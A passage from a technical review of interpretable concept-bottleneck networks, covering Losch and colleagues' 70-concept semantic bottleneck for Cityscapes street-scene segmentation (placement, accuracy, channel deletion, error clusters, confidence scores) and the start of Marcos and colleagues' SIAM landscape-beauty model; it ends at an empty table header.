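Broden+ also has labels for whole objects, some of which are Cityscapes classes, but Losch and colleagues left these out. A "car" channel would add little to what the output already shows, and the network would just be doing the segmentation at an earlier layer. They wanted concepts that could serve as reasons for a class, just as a wheel and a windshield are reasons to think something is a car.

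But the exclusion isn't complete, because each part belongs to a particular object. Six channels represent wheels, one for each of six kinds of vehicle. Distinguishing a car's wheel from a van's requires evidence about the whole vehicle, so a channel that does this well already contains some information about the object's class.

The vocabulary also covers the classes unevenly. A person has 14 parts, while road has only the crosswalk and sky has only the cloud, so no channel is named after plain asphalt or a clear sky. Sidewalk, fence, pole, traffic sign and terrain have no parts, so the network has to recognize them from materials such as stone, metal and foliage, or from what is nearby. In the later journal article *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) name columns, stairways and free-standing mirrors and doors as further candidates. They rejected most of these because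 the list already included them as parts of something else or because the labelled examples came from very different scenes, such as rooms.

### Building the network

The construction has four steps:

1. Train the host on Cityscapes in the usual way.
2. Freeze the host, run the Broden+ images through it, and train concept detectors on the output of one of its layers.
3. Insert the detectors after that layer, and replace the first layer downstream with one that accepts 70 channels.
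4. Train the downstream layers on Cityscapes again, with the upstream layers and the detectors frozen.

The detectors are as simple as possible. Let x be the list of channel values at one location, for example 1,024 numbers after the fourth block of ResNet. The bottleneck computes

p = W_p x + b_p  (59 part values)

m = W_m x + b_m  (11 material values)

and passes on both lists, one after the other. Here W_p is a table of 59 × 1,024 weights, W_m is a table of 11 × 1,024, and b_p and b_m hold one constant per concept. This is a 1 × 1 convolution, which means that the layer uses the same weights at every location and looks at one location at a time. After the fourth block, the whole bottleneck has 70 × 1,025 = 71,750 trainable numbers, which is tiny for a network of this kind. Such a layer can detect a concept only if a weighted sum of the host's features is enough to pick it out.

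Parts and materials have separate losses. For a pixel whose true part is t, and for one whose true material is u, the losses are

L_parts = −log( exp(p_t) / Σ_j exp(p_j) )

L_materials = −log( exp(m_u) / Σ_k exp(m_k) )

The fraction inside each logarithm is a softmax, which turns a list of values into positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose there were only three parts and a wheel pixel had the values 3 for wheel, 1 for door and 0 for window. The softmax would give the wheel a share of 0.84, and the loss would be 0.17. If the wheel's value fell to 1, its share would be 0.42 and the loss would be 0.86.

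Two losses are necessary because a pixel can be both a part and a material. A pixel on a tyre, for example, belongs to a wheel and is made of rubber. With one softmax over all 70 concepts, the wheel and rubber channels could not both be close to 1, and training would push one of them down.

The downstream layers receive the values p and m, not the shares, because applying the softmax there lowered accuracy. The concept values can therefore be negative or very large. Adding the same amount to all 59 part values doesn't change the shares, so the loss constrains only the differences between the part channels. The downstream layers can also use the overall level of the part values.

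This is what Koh and colleagues call sequential training, so the segmentation task cannot change what the detectors respond to. Losch and colleagues also considered training everything from scratch with an added concept loss, but noted that the losses must be balanced carefully.

Losch, Fritz and Schiele also froze the host because the Cityscapes images have no labels for the Broden+ concepts, as they explain in *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a short workshop version of the work. Bird networks like those of Koh and colleagues learn attributes and species from the same photographs, whereas here the concept labels and the task labels can come from different collections. This makes the method much easier to apply to a new task. But the detectors learn from photographs unlike the ones the network will use them on, so a detector that finds wheels reliably in Broden+ may do worse on a dark row of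 parked cars in Cityscapes.

Losch and colleagues use one layer to detect both parts and materials, and they had to find out by experiment where in the network it works best. Xiao and colleagues' own network detected parts from a mixture of features at all levels and materials from the highest-resolution features, since surface texture is local.

### Accuracy by placement

In 2019, Losch and colleagues inserted the 70-concept layer at six places in PSPNet, one at a time, and trained the downstream layers for 10,000 steps. The table gives percentages on the validation images. "Channels replaced" is the number of PSPNet channels that the 70 concepts replace.

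| Network | Channels replaced | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | – | 78.5 | 95.2 |
| PSPNet, trained 10,000 steps longer | – | 76.2 | 95.6 |
| Bottleneck after block 1 | 128 | 74.4 | 95.5 |
| Bottleneck after block 2 | 256 | 74.7 | 95.5 |
| Bottleneck after block 3 | 512 | 73.1 | 95.1 |
| Bottleneck after block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2 | 95.5 |
| Bottleneck after the pyramid | 4,096 | 72.8 | 94.7 |
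| Bottleneck at the penultimate layer | 512 | 65.1 | 94.3 |

Every bottleneck lowered mIoU compared with the original PSPNet, by 2.3 points after block 4 and by 13.4 points at the penultimate layer, but three of the six slightly raised pixel accuracy. The control in the second row of the table, a PSPNet trained for longer without any bottleneck, helps explain this. Its mIoU also fell by 2.3 points while its pixel accuracy rose by 0.4, which Losch and colleagues attribute to the training loss.

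That is a plausible explanation, but the extra training also differed from the host's original training in other ways. Because of limited hardware, Losch and colleagues cut smaller pieces from the images (651 pixels wide instead of 713) and split each batch of 16 images into parts. They also left out an auxiliary loss that Zhao and colleagues had applied partway through the network. Zhao and colleagues stress that PSPNet needs large batches, and in 2021 Losch and colleagues found that reducing the batch from 16 images to 4 lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 77.6% to 76.2% without a bottleneck. Some of the control's drop may therefore come from these settings.

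The control is the better baseline for measuring the effect of the bottleneck because it had the same amount of extra training. Compared with the control, the bottleneck after block 4 lost no mIoU and only 0.1 points of pixel accuracy. The bottleneck after the pyramid lost 3.4 points of mIoU, and the one at the penultimate layer lost 11.1. Compared with the original PSPNet, however, the bottleneck after block 4 still lost 2.3 points, so someone who only wants the most accurate segmentation would keep the original.

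All these differences look small in pixel accuracy, so the share of wrongly labelled pixels is more informative. It is 4.4% for the control, 5.3% with the bottleneck after the pyramid and 5.7% with the bottleneck at the penultimate layer. The network with the penultimate-layer bottleneck therefore mislabels about 30% more pixels than the control.

The large loss near the output probably has to do with how little of the network remains after the bottleneck. A bottleneck after the penultimate layer is followed only by the final classifier, which has to choose among 19 classes from the concept values. With a bottleneck after the pyramid, the classifier uses the concept values in a neighbourhood of 3 × 3 locations. A bottleneck after block 4 is followed by the last and widest stage of ResNet, the pyramid and the classifier. All three are retrained and can combine weak concept evidence from across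 the picture.

This advantage comes with reduced legibility. Each layer after the bottleneck adds processing between the concepts and the answer, in channels that nobody has named. A reader of the block 4 network can see which parts and materials it detected, but not easily how they led to "truck" instead of "bus". The pyramid placement makes the step from concepts to answer much shorter but gives less accurate results.

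Accuracy falls from block 2 to block 3 and then rises at block 4, which is harder to explain. The paper reports one result per placement and doesn't estimate how much results would vary between runs, so differences of about a point may not mean much.

### How many concepts are enough?

With the bottleneck after the pyramid, Losch and colleagues also varied the number of concepts. Starting from all 377, they manually removed first concepts such as furniture and household appliances, then those related to animals, and finally very specific parts such as eyebrows.

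| Concepts | Parts | Materials | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mIoU compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 377 | 351 | 26 | 95.7 | 76.4 | +0.2 |
| 162 | 144 | 18 | 95.7 | 76.0 | −0.2 |
| 70 | 59 | 11 | 94.3 | 72.8 | −3.4 |
| 36 | 30 | 6 | 93.3 | 65.1 | −11.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 82.1 | 26.0 | −50.2 |

(The paper gives the pixel accuracy of the 70-concept network as 94.7% in one table and 94.3% in the other, without explaining the difference.)

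With 377 concepts the network did slightly better than the control, so a long enough list of concepts removes the measurable loss even at this late layer. Cutting the list to 162 made little difference. Pixel accuracy was still 93.3% with only 36 concepts, but mIoU fell 3.2 points between 162 and 70 concepts and another 7.7 between 70 and 36. Losch and colleagues describe accuracy as fairly robust to the number of concepts, which fits the pixel accuracy results better than the mIoU results.

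The two measures can give very different results. With six concepts, the network labelled 82.1% of the pixels correctly, but its mIoU was only 26.0%. For comparison, Cordts and colleagues got an mIoU of 21% on the test images without segmenting anything. They reduced the true labels of each test image to a very coarse grid, found the training image with the most similar grid, and copied its labels.

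The step from 162 to 70 concepts is the most puzzling. Losch and colleagues removed animal concepts, which are of little use for telling a sidewalk from a road, yet mIoU fell by more than three points. The animal channels probably carried other information that the downstream layers could use. If so, the 377-concept network may owe some of its accuracy to the number of its channels rather than to the concepts assigned to them.

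Using 70 is therefore a compromise. A person can look through 70 maps, many of which belong to familiar groups, while 377 would be tiring and would include many unrelated to streets. But at this placement, the loss of accuracy becomes clear with the shorter list.

### The 2021 rerun

The journal article repeats the placement experiment with new baselines and a second host network. Losch and colleagues trained both PSPNet and MS-OCRNet themselves for 200 epochs, or passes through the 2,975 training images. MS-OCRNet is newer and also builds on ResNet-101, but it replaces the pyramid with a module that gathers context by object and at several image scales. After inserting the bottleneck, they trained the downstream layers for another 60 epochs. At 16 images per step, this took about 11,000 steps, close to the 10,000 used in 2019, but the image pieces now had PSPNet's full width of 713 pixels.

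The channel counts show that the stages in the article are the same places as the blocks in the 2019 paper. Stage 3 and block 3 both have 512 channels, and stage 4 and block 4 both have 1,024. The workshop version by Losch and colleagues also uses the term "block", with the same counts. The table gives the mIoU for 70 concepts from both papers.

| Placement (2021 name) | 2019 name | Channels replaced | PSPNet, 2019 | PSPNet, 2021 | MS-OCRNet, 2021 |
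|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | – | 78.5 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| Stage 3 | Block 3 | 512 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Stage 4 | Block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| Stage 5 | – | 2,048 | – | – | 77.3 |
| Pyramid | Pyramid | 4,096 | 72.8 | 74.7 | – |

The losses in PSPNet are now 1.2 points after stage 3, 0.2 after stage 4 and 2.9 after the pyramid. In MS-OCRNet they are 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3 points after stages 3, 4 and 5. Stage 4 is again the best place for the bottleneck in PSPNet, but in MS-OCRNet accuracy declines steadily as the bottleneck moves towards the output. Both networks lose the most accuracy with the latest placement.

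All three PSPNet bottlenecks scored 1.2 to 3.3 points higher in 2021 than in 2019, with the same concepts and design. Some of the drop in performance in the first paper therefore came from how Losch and colleagues trained the networks rather than from the bottleneck.

The 2021 comparison lacks a control that the 2019 one had, a host trained for the extra 60 epochs without a bottleneck. In 2019, such a control reduced the apparent loss after block 4 from 2.3 points to zero. Without one, it's unclear whether the extra training helped or hurt the 2021 bottleneck networks, and a difference as small as 0.2 points could easily have been reversed.

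The PSPNet baseline is also a little low. The article calls its 77.6% on par with the official 78.4%, but Zhao and colleagues obtained that figure on the test images, not the validation images. A closer comparison is the 78.6% on the validation images that PSPNet's first author later listed in the *semseg* code (Zhao, 2019), for the same network after 200 epochs on the same training images. The stage 4 bottleneck is 1.2 points below that figure.

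In results from 2021, layers with 20 to 100 channels, placed after the pyramid and trained only on the segmentation task without concept labels, reached between 75.4% and 77.5%, compared with 74.7% for the 70 named channels. A narrow layer can thus come very close to the baseline if its channels don't have to match predefined concepts. Most of the loss after the pyramid probably comes from fixing the concepts in advance or learning them on other photographs, and less from having so few channels.

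### Was the accuracy recovered?

The claim holds best for the bottleneck after the fourth block of PSPNet, which matched the fine-tuned control in 2019 and came within 0.2 points of the retrained host in 2021. Going from 1,024 unnamed channels to 70 named ones with so little loss contradicts the older belief that working through concepts must make a network much less accurate. The claim is too strong for the pyramid, where both papers show a loss of about three points against their fairest baseline, and it fails at the penultimate layer.

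The comparison also depends on the measure, because in the 2019 paper the block 4 network exceeded the original PSPNet in pixel accuracy, by 95.5% to 95.2%, but fell short of it in mIoU. Cityscapes scores networks by IoU, with good reason, because in traffic a missed motorbike matters more than a ragged edge along the road. None of the networks in the 2019 paper reached the 96.1% pixel accuracy that Zhao lists for PSPNet.

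Even mIoU may understate the harm. A nearby car contributes far more pixels than a distant one, so a network can miss many distant cars and still have a high IoU for the class. Cordts and colleagues therefore proposed a second score for people and vehicles that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. On the test images, PSPNet scored 56.7% on this measure and 78.4% on the ordinary one. Neither bottleneck paper reports the second score, so their results don't show whether the bottleneck makes distant pedestrians harder to find.

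The phrase "state of the art" also needs qualification. PSPNet led the field in 2016, but stronger networks had overtaken it by the time of the rerun. Losch and colleagues acknowledge that MS-OCRNet had reached 85.1% with its full training scheme, which adds a second collection of street scenes, automatic labels for the roughly labelled images, and the validation images themselves. To compare the two hosts, they trained MS-OCRNet with PSPNet's simpler scheme, which gave a baseline of 79.6%.

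Accuracy on Cityscapes has since risen a little further. HyperAI's table of published results, *semantic segmentation on cityscapes*, lists 86.1% for InternImage-H, and newer networks may have scored higher. The best figure for a 70-concept bottleneck is about eight points lower, at 78.2%. Most of that gap comes from the host networks and their training data, because the same MS-OCRNet without a bottleneck scored only 1.4 points higher. Losch and colleagues did not insert their layer into a network that scores 85% or more. The loss may be larger there if such a network depends on finer distinctions than 70 parts and materials can express.

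## Reading and editing the street-scene channels

In the 2019 paper, Losch and colleagues used the 70 channels in three ways. They deleted the evidence for a class to see whether its pixels changed label, examined the channel values behind the network's mistakes, and trained extra classifiers on the channels to separate reliable predictions from doubtful ones. They did not repeat these experiments in their 2021 article, so the results come from one paper and one host network, PSPNet.

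### Deleting the evidence for a class

If a network recognizes buildings by their windows, doors and roofs, it should stop recognizing them when those channels no longer report anything. Losch and colleagues consider this a necessary sanity check on the downstream layers. It has three steps:

1. Run an image through the upstream layers and the bottleneck to get the 70 maps.
2. In every channel related to the chosen class, set all positive values to zero. Each value a becomes min(a, 0), so negative values stay as they are.
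3. Run the downstream layers again on the edited maps and compare the new segmentation with the old one.

They first tried this on a single street scene, deleting the building concepts. The network relabelled the building as wall when the bottleneck was after block 4, and as sky when it was after the pyramid. Few other pixels changed in either case.

They then repeated the test on all 500 validation images for four classes. The table gives the IoU of six classes in percent.

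| Placement | Concepts deleted | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorbike | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| Block 4 | Building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| Block 4 | Car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Block 4 | Motorbike | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| Block 4 | Bicycle | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
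| Pyramid | Building | 25.5 | 36.8 | 92.5 | 70.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
| Pyramid | Car | 90.3 | 48.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 56.4 | 73.5 |
| Pyramid | Motorbike | 90.8 | 50.3 | 93.2 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 73.0 |
| Pyramid | Bicycle | 90.9 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 |

At block 4, deleting the building concepts lowered the IoU for buildings from 91.4 to 0.0, and deleting the car concepts also reduced the IoU for cars to 0.0. The IoU for motorbikes and bicycles fell below 10. The downstream layers depend on the channels one would expect.

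At block 4, deleting the bicycle concepts changed the scores for buildings and cars by 0.3 points or less, so disturbing the bottleneck does not by itself ruin the segmentation. A stricter control would delete the same number of channels at random, as *Concepts in Motion* (2025) does with a concept bottleneck for video. Losch and colleagues report no such control, and their edits probably differed in size, since a car has nine part channels and a motorbike three. They also don't list the channels they deleted for each class, so it is unclear whether "building concepts" include materials such as brick.

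The table has only one unedited row, which can't apply to both networks because their mIoU differed by more than three points. The row probably belongs to the block 4 network, where trucks score 80.1 and 81.0 when the motorbike or bicycle concepts are deleted, close to the unedited 81.1. In the network with the bottleneck after the pyramid, trucks score between 70.1 and 71.2 in all three edits that leave the car concepts alone, so that network's unedited score was probably about 71. If so, deleting the car concepts there lowered the truck score by about 43 points, not the 53 that the table suggests.

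### Shared parts, or pixels with a new label?

Some edits also sharply lowered the score for a second class. At block 4, walls fell from 51.4 to 2.8 along with buildings, trucks from 81.1 to 5.6 along with cars, and motorbikes from 63.2 to 11.6 along with bicycles.

One explanation is that related classes share parts. The building parts include "wall", while Cityscapes has a separate class for free-standing walls. Trucks have only two channels, wheel and windshield, so the network may recognize them partly by the doors, headlights and bumpers it learned from cars. Losch and colleagues point out that wheels and handlebars belong to both bicycles and motorbikes.

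But a class's IoU also falls when other pixels wrongly receive its label, so the score for walls could drop sharply even if the network still recognized every wall. The block 4 network relabelled the building in the example image as wall. If a set of images had 30 building pixels for every wall pixel, and the network labelled all of these pixels "wall", the IoU for walls would be 1/31, or about 3%.

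Similarly, the model may have labelled cars as trucks when the car concepts were deleted, and bicycles as motorbikes when the bicycle concepts were deleted. This would explain why deleting the bicycle concepts hurt motorbikes more than deleting the motorbike concepts hurt bicycles, which lost only 2.1 points. If motorbikes are rarer, relabelling a few of them as bicycles adds few errors to the larger class. Relabelling could also explain why walls lost 18 points when the car concepts were deleted, since cars and walls have no obvious parts in common.

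Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to edit the network. If trucks depend on car channels, one can't suppress false evidence for a car without also making trucks harder to recognize. If the pixels only changed label, the truck evidence is intact and the network has chosen the most similar class, which is fairly sensible behaviour. Counting the labels that the affected pixels received would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper shows the new labels only for the one example image. Both effects could easily be present at once.

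### What survives after the pyramid

The same edits were less thorough after the pyramid. IoU was still 25.5% for buildings, 25.7% for cars and 39.1% for bicycles. An IoU of 25.5% means that at least 25.5% of building pixels were still labeled as building, because the union of the predicted and true regions is at least as large as the true region. The classifier could therefore still find many buildings when none of the deleted channels had a positive value.

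Some of the remaining evidence may come from other channels. If the edit left the material channels intact, those for glass and stone may still provide evidence of a building, since both materials are common in buildings. The bus channel may respond to shop windows if they look enough like bus windows. The pyramid features also summarize each location's surroundings, so channels named after other things may reflect a nearby building.

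Setting a channel to zero may also not fully remove the concept, because the bottleneck passes on raw scores, where zero doesn't mean "absent". If the roof channel is usually around −3 where there is no roof, zero is unusually high and may still count as weak evidence for a roof to the classifier. Replacing each value with the channel's average at places without the concept would remove it more cleanly. The paper doesn't give these averages, so it's unclear how much difference this would make.

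Editing a class's channel at block 4 removes the class completely but can badly affect its neighbours. Other classes usually suffer less damage if the edit is made after the pyramid, but part of the target class remains.

Even completely deleting a group of channels shows only that the output depends on them. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos et al., 2020) criticizes the design because the decoder between the concepts and the output is highly non-linear, which makes their connection hard to study. One can't calculate the effect of an edit from the weights, as one can with ScenarioNet's linear classifier, so one has to make the edit and run the network. The effect of changing two concepts together may also differ from the sum of their separate effects.

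### Did anyone repair a mistake?

The introduction of the 2019 paper proposes a more ambitious use of editing, which is to answer the question "does adding this semantic evidence flip the classification result to the correct label?" For example, someone might raise the "leg" and "torso" channels at the location of a missed pedestrian and check whether the label changes to person.

The paper reports no such repair. All of its edits are deletions, and all make the segmentation worse. Its error analysis uses "counterfactual" to mean the average channel values of the most similar group of correctly classified samples. Losch and colleagues compared these averages with the values behind a mistake, but did not put the averages into the network. They chose this comparison over searching for an edit that changes the output because such a search can find adversarial examples, small and meaningless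 changes that fool a network.

Successful deletions are weak evidence that repairs would work. An edit can delete a class just by breaking a pattern that the downstream layers use to detect it, but a repair has to produce a pattern that those layers classify correctly, and the other 60 or so channels may still support the wrong class.

Later researchers corrected individual predictions in image classifiers. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, let users raise or lower a concept's score in one region of an image and rerun the final layer. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the scores of concepts labelled as present corrected 41.08% of the wrong predictions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed 2.67% of the right ones. But these networks assign one class to a whole image and have a simpler path from concepts to output, so these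 results don't apply directly to street scenes.

### Sorting mistakes into clusters

To read the channels, Losch and colleagues switched to the version with the bottleneck after the pyramid. Its classifier uses only a 3 × 3 block of locations around each pixel, so a person can inspect nearly everything behind a decision. The nine locations usually have similar values, and averaging them reduces the input from 630 numbers to 70. Losch and colleagues then rescaled each channel to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the validation images, so a value of +4 for "skin" is four standard deviations above that channel's mean.

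They took samples from the validation images and from the 20,000 roughly labelled training images, leaving out region borders and very small errors. They then grouped the samples with Ward's method, a form of agglomerative clustering. The method starts with each sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variation within clusters. This produces a tree with all the samples at the top and single samples at the bottom.

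To choose the final clusters, the algorithm goes down the tree until a cluster has at most 150 samples and at least 90% of them share the same type of outcome, such as a correct prediction or an error. Losch and colleagues picked these limits because the resulting error clusters looked most coherent to them. The paper gives statistics for three classes.

| | Person | Car | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
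| Samples | 236,346 | 369,136 | 215,640 |
| Samples with errors | 36,326 | 169,116 | 39,240 |
| Error clusters with more than two samples | 1,105 | 2,833 | 855 |
| Share of error samples in these clusters | 96.9% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Average samples per cluster | 31.9 | 59.1 | 45.1 |
| Average images per cluster | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The share of errors in this table isn't the network's error rate. For both people and cars, subtracting the errors from the total leaves exactly 200,020 correct samples, so the researchers probably capped that number. That would explain how errors can make up 46% of the car samples even though the network segments cars very well.

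### Beacons with skin and feet

From the clusters, Losch and colleagues identified three patterns: misread image features, conflicting evidence and missing evidence.

Losch and colleagues' example of misread features is a cluster of 41 samples from three images of construction beacons, the striped markers at roadworks. The network labelled the beacons as people instead of traffic signs. The "skin" channel was more than four standard deviations above its mean, and "foot" was also high. They suspect that the beacons' colour caused the skin response. The wrong predictions were also highly confident, with a gap of over 90 percentage points between the probabilities of the network's first and second choices.

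In a similar mistake, the network labelled a person's shadow on the road as a person. The person channels, especially "foot", were clearly active. All 15 samples in this cluster came from one image.

The evidence conflicted when a person stood between parked cars. Both the person and car channels responded, and the network labelled the person as car. This cluster had 101 samples from nine images. In another example, the network labelled a person in front of a building as building. Losch and colleagues believe that evidence from the surroundings spreads into the person's location and outweighs the correct evidence.

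The conflict is harder to judge from the paper's diagrams because they average the channels of each object. For a person, the average covers 14 parts, including ears and eyebrows, which are hardly visible from a moving car. A low average for "person" may therefore hide strong responses to legs and a torso. The appendix is more useful because it shows the individual channels.

Missing evidence was most common in dark or blurry regions. But in one image, a person stood in a doorway with clearly visible legs, and the channels for leg, torso and foot still showed almost nothing. The network labelled the person as building. Losch and colleagues conclude that the layers before the bottleneck may have lost the information.

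An engineer can use these readings to decide where to look first. A skin detector that responds to beacons probably needs training images that contain beacons. If a person left no trace in the channels, no change to the layers after the bottleneck could recover them. If the channels hold conflicting evidence, the downstream layers may have weighed it badly, or the upstream layers may have mixed the person with the cars. Losch and colleagues suggest placing bottlenecks at several depths to see where evidence disappears, which they still listed as future work in 2021.

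They could have tested the explanations with the tool from their first experiment. If "skin" and "foot" caused the network to label the beacon a person, lowering both there should have changed the label. Because everything passes through the bottleneck, the wrong label must come from its values, but the most unusual value isn't necessarily the most influential.

### How general are the patterns?

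The averages of 1.3 and 1.4 images per cluster are the main reason for doubt. Every cluster comes from at least one image, so an average of 1.3 means at least about two thirds of the clusters come from a single image. Neighbouring pixels on the same object have nearly the same channel values, so a cluster of 32 samples may be one mistake counted 32 times. The clusters with beacons and parked cars covered more images than average.

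The cutoff of 150 samples may have split some wider patterns into several clusters. But Losch and colleagues hoped error patterns would allow simple safeguards that catch mistakes while a system is running, and a pattern from one photograph is a poor basis for one. They report no test of whether the clusters also match mistakes in new images. There are 1,105 error clusters for people alone, so nobody is likely to inspect them all by hand.

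The three patterns are more general than the individual clusters, partly because they cover most of the ways a network can choose the wrong class. The channels can support only the wrong class, both classes or neither, which correspond roughly to misread features, conflicting evidence and missing evidence. In the remaining case, the channels clearly support only the right class, but the downstream layers still choose the wrong one. None of the paper's examples is of this kind, but such cases may exist, since the paper doesn't count how many clusters fit each pattern.

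It is also unknown whether the channels help people find the causes of errors. Losch and colleagues chose and interpreted the examples themselves and did not test the channels with engineers. Bucher and colleagues did ask users to find faults in their generated text, although those users could also see the photograph. A comparable test could give one group of engineers the image and the wrong segmentation, and give another group the 70 maps as well. If the second group more often chose a change that fixed the network, that would be good evidence that the channels help with diagnosis.

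### Which predictions can one trust?

The last experiment uses the channels to estimate whether a prediction is correct. For each class, Losch and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the bottleneck values whether the class was present at a pixel. It used the same 3 × 3 block of locations as the network's own classifier. They tried both a single linear layer and a classifier with one hidden layer of 350 units.

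The small classifiers were trained on the rough Cityscapes labels, excluding all pixels that the bottleneck network had classified wrongly. This also removed many pixels with faulty labels, but it left the training data with no examples of the errors that the classifiers were supposed to reveal.

At test time, the network chooses a class for each pixel, and the small classifier for that class then gives a score between 0 and 1 that serves as the confidence. Losch and colleagues ranked all the validation pixels by this score and measured accuracy along the ranking. They report 99% accuracy on the 76.3% of pixels with the highest scores.

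This sounds more impressive than it is, because the network already labels about 95% of all pixels correctly. If the 99% applies to the whole selected group, as the paper's description suggests, one can work out the accuracy of the rest. Using the paper's overall figure of 94.7%, the remaining 23.7% of pixels have an accuracy of

(94.7 − 0.99 × 76.3) / 23.7 ≈ 0.81

The ranking therefore separates safer pixels from riskier ones, with error rates of about 1% and 19%. About one in seven errors is still in the safer group. A perfect ranking would put all the errors last, so about 96% of the pixels could be selected before accuracy fell to 99%.

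Losch and colleagues compared their method with the usual way to estimate confidence, the gap between the network's two highest class probabilities, which requires no extra training. The version of their method with a hidden layer did marginally worse, so someone who only wants to rank predictions by confidence has no reason to use the concept-based method.

Its advantage would have to be that people can understand the scores. With the linear version, one can see how much each channel adds to the confidence that a pixel shows a car. With 350 hidden units, the input channels still have names, but the calculation is much harder to follow. The paper compares this second version with the ordinary method.

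The scores may still help in choosing concepts. They ranked pixels better for classes with closely related concepts in the bottleneck than for classes without them, which suggests that adding concepts for the latter could help. But some classes are also harder to segment than others, so the missing concepts may not fully explain the difference.

The 76.3% figure also combines all classes, so it doesn't show how well the method finds mistakes about people. The beacons would be a good test because the network was over 90% confident by the ordinary measure. A classifier that had learned what real people look like in the 70 channels might detect that a beacon with skin and feet lacks other parts of a person. The skin and feet might also mislead it, and the paper doesn't report the classifier's score for the beacons.

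## Rating landscapes through 33 scene attributes

In 2019, Marcos and colleagues designed Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps (SIAM), which uses 33 attributes, such as still water, metal and farming, to predict how beautiful people will find a landscape. SIAM has only a weighted sum after the bottleneck, while the street-scene network has several layers. This makes each attribute's contribution easy to calculate, but it also means that no attribute can change how another affects the prediction. A 2020 successor was designed to remove this limit.

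### Ratings from one collection, attributes from another

The beauty ratings come from ScenicOrNot, an online game in which visitors rate random photographs of Great Britain from 1 (not scenic) to 10 (very scenic). It has over 1.5 million ratings of 217,000 photographs, which cover nearly 95% of the country's one-kilometre squares (Seresinhe, Preis and Moat, 2017, *Using deep learning to quantify the beauty of outdoor places*). The photographs come from a project that documents what each square looks like, so they include industrial sites and dull fields as well as mountains. Marcos and colleagues took 200,000 of them, each with at least three ratings, and trained on 150,000.

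The attributes come from SUN Attributes, a smaller collection whose labels record which of 102 attributes each photograph has. These attributes include materials, activities and general properties such as "natural". Marcos and colleagues chose 33 that seemed relevant to landscapes and used about 14,300 photographs, 11,414 of them for training. The labels apply to whole photographs and don't show where in the image an attribute appears.

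People disagree about beauty, so nobody can check a beauty score just by looking at the picture. Marcos and colleagues therefore wanted the score to depend on more objective elements that a person can check.

### From 33 maps to one score

The function f is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that outputs one map per attribute. Each map has 15 × 15 locations, and SIAM uses the central 11 × 11 to reduce distortions from the image border. Let A_i(p) be the value of attribute i at location p. To learn from the attribute labels, the network averages each map and turns the average into a probability:

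a_i = σ(mean of A_i(p) over all p),  σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The function g, which calculates the beauty score y, uses the maps instead of these probabilities:

z_i = Σ_p T_i(p) A_i(p)

y = b + Σ_i w_i z_i

Here T_i is a spatial template, a grid of 121 learned weights that determine how much attribute i matters at each location. The weight w_i scales the whole attribute, and the constant b can account for the average rating.

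Suppose the maps had only four locations. The map for "still water" has the values −1 and −1 at the top and 2 and 4 at the bottom, and its template has weights of 0.1 at the top and 0.2 at the bottom. Then

z = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.0

The map's average is 1, so the network gives a 73% probability that the photograph contains still water. If w is 0.5, still water adds 0.5 points to the score. With b = 4.4 and no other contributions, the score would be 4.9.

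As with ScenarioNet, the weights also show how editing an attribute would change the score. Raising A_i(p) by δ changes the score by w_i T_i(p) δ, so reducing the 4 in the example to 0 would lower the score by 0.4 points. Marcos and colleagues report no such edits.

The individual attributes have no constant term, which was meant to ensure that an attribute contributes only if the network detects it. But under the model's formulas, the attribute maps can contain negative values, and must do so for absent attributes. For example, a probability of 5% requires a map average of about −3. If "metal" has a negative template and its map is negative everywhere, their product is positive, so the absence of metal raises the score. A reader who sees that metal contributed positively could easily conclude that the network found metal and raised the score because of it.

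The learned templates mostly match common ideas about scenery. Hiking, rugged terrain, ocean, still water and ice (which includes snow) raised the score most consistently, while metal, glass, wire, transport and dryness lowered it. The effect of some attributes depended on where they appeared in the photograph. Farming, for example, raised the score somewhat in the lower half and lowered it in the top third.

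### Joint training at 1 to 0.1

No photograph in the training data has both a beauty rating and attribute labels. Marcos and colleagues therefore trained f on SUN Attributes first, and then trained f and g together on both collections in alternation. A photograph from SUN Attributes changes only f, through the attribute loss, and one from ScenicOrNot changes both f and g, through the squared error of the score. The combined loss is

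L = L_SUN + 0.1 L_SoN

where

L_SUN = −(1/33) Σ_i [ā_i log a_i + (1 − ā_i) log(1 − a_i)]

L_SoN = (y − ȳ)²

Here ā_i is 1 if the photograph has attribute i and 0 otherwise, and ȳ is its average rating.

The factor of 0.1 is meant to stop the network from making its attributes less accurate to improve its scores. The ratings still had a considerable influence on f. The factor doesn't make the attributes ten times as influential, because the two losses have different scales. An error of 1.24 points gives a squared error of about 1.5, which adds 0.15 to the combined loss. The attribute loss is 0.69 for a network that gives every attribute a probability of 50%, and it falls as the network learns.

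### The cost in accuracy

Marcos and colleagues compared SIAM with a ResNet-50 that predicts the rating directly. They also tested a version of SIAM that freezes the attribute layers after the first stage and trains only g on the ratings.

The table reports the accuracy of the ratings as root mean square error (RMSE) and Kendall's τ. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, in rating points. Kendall's τ is the share of all photograph pairs that the network ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The last column gives the average precision for the attributes.

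| Network | RMSE | Kendall's τ | Attribute precision |
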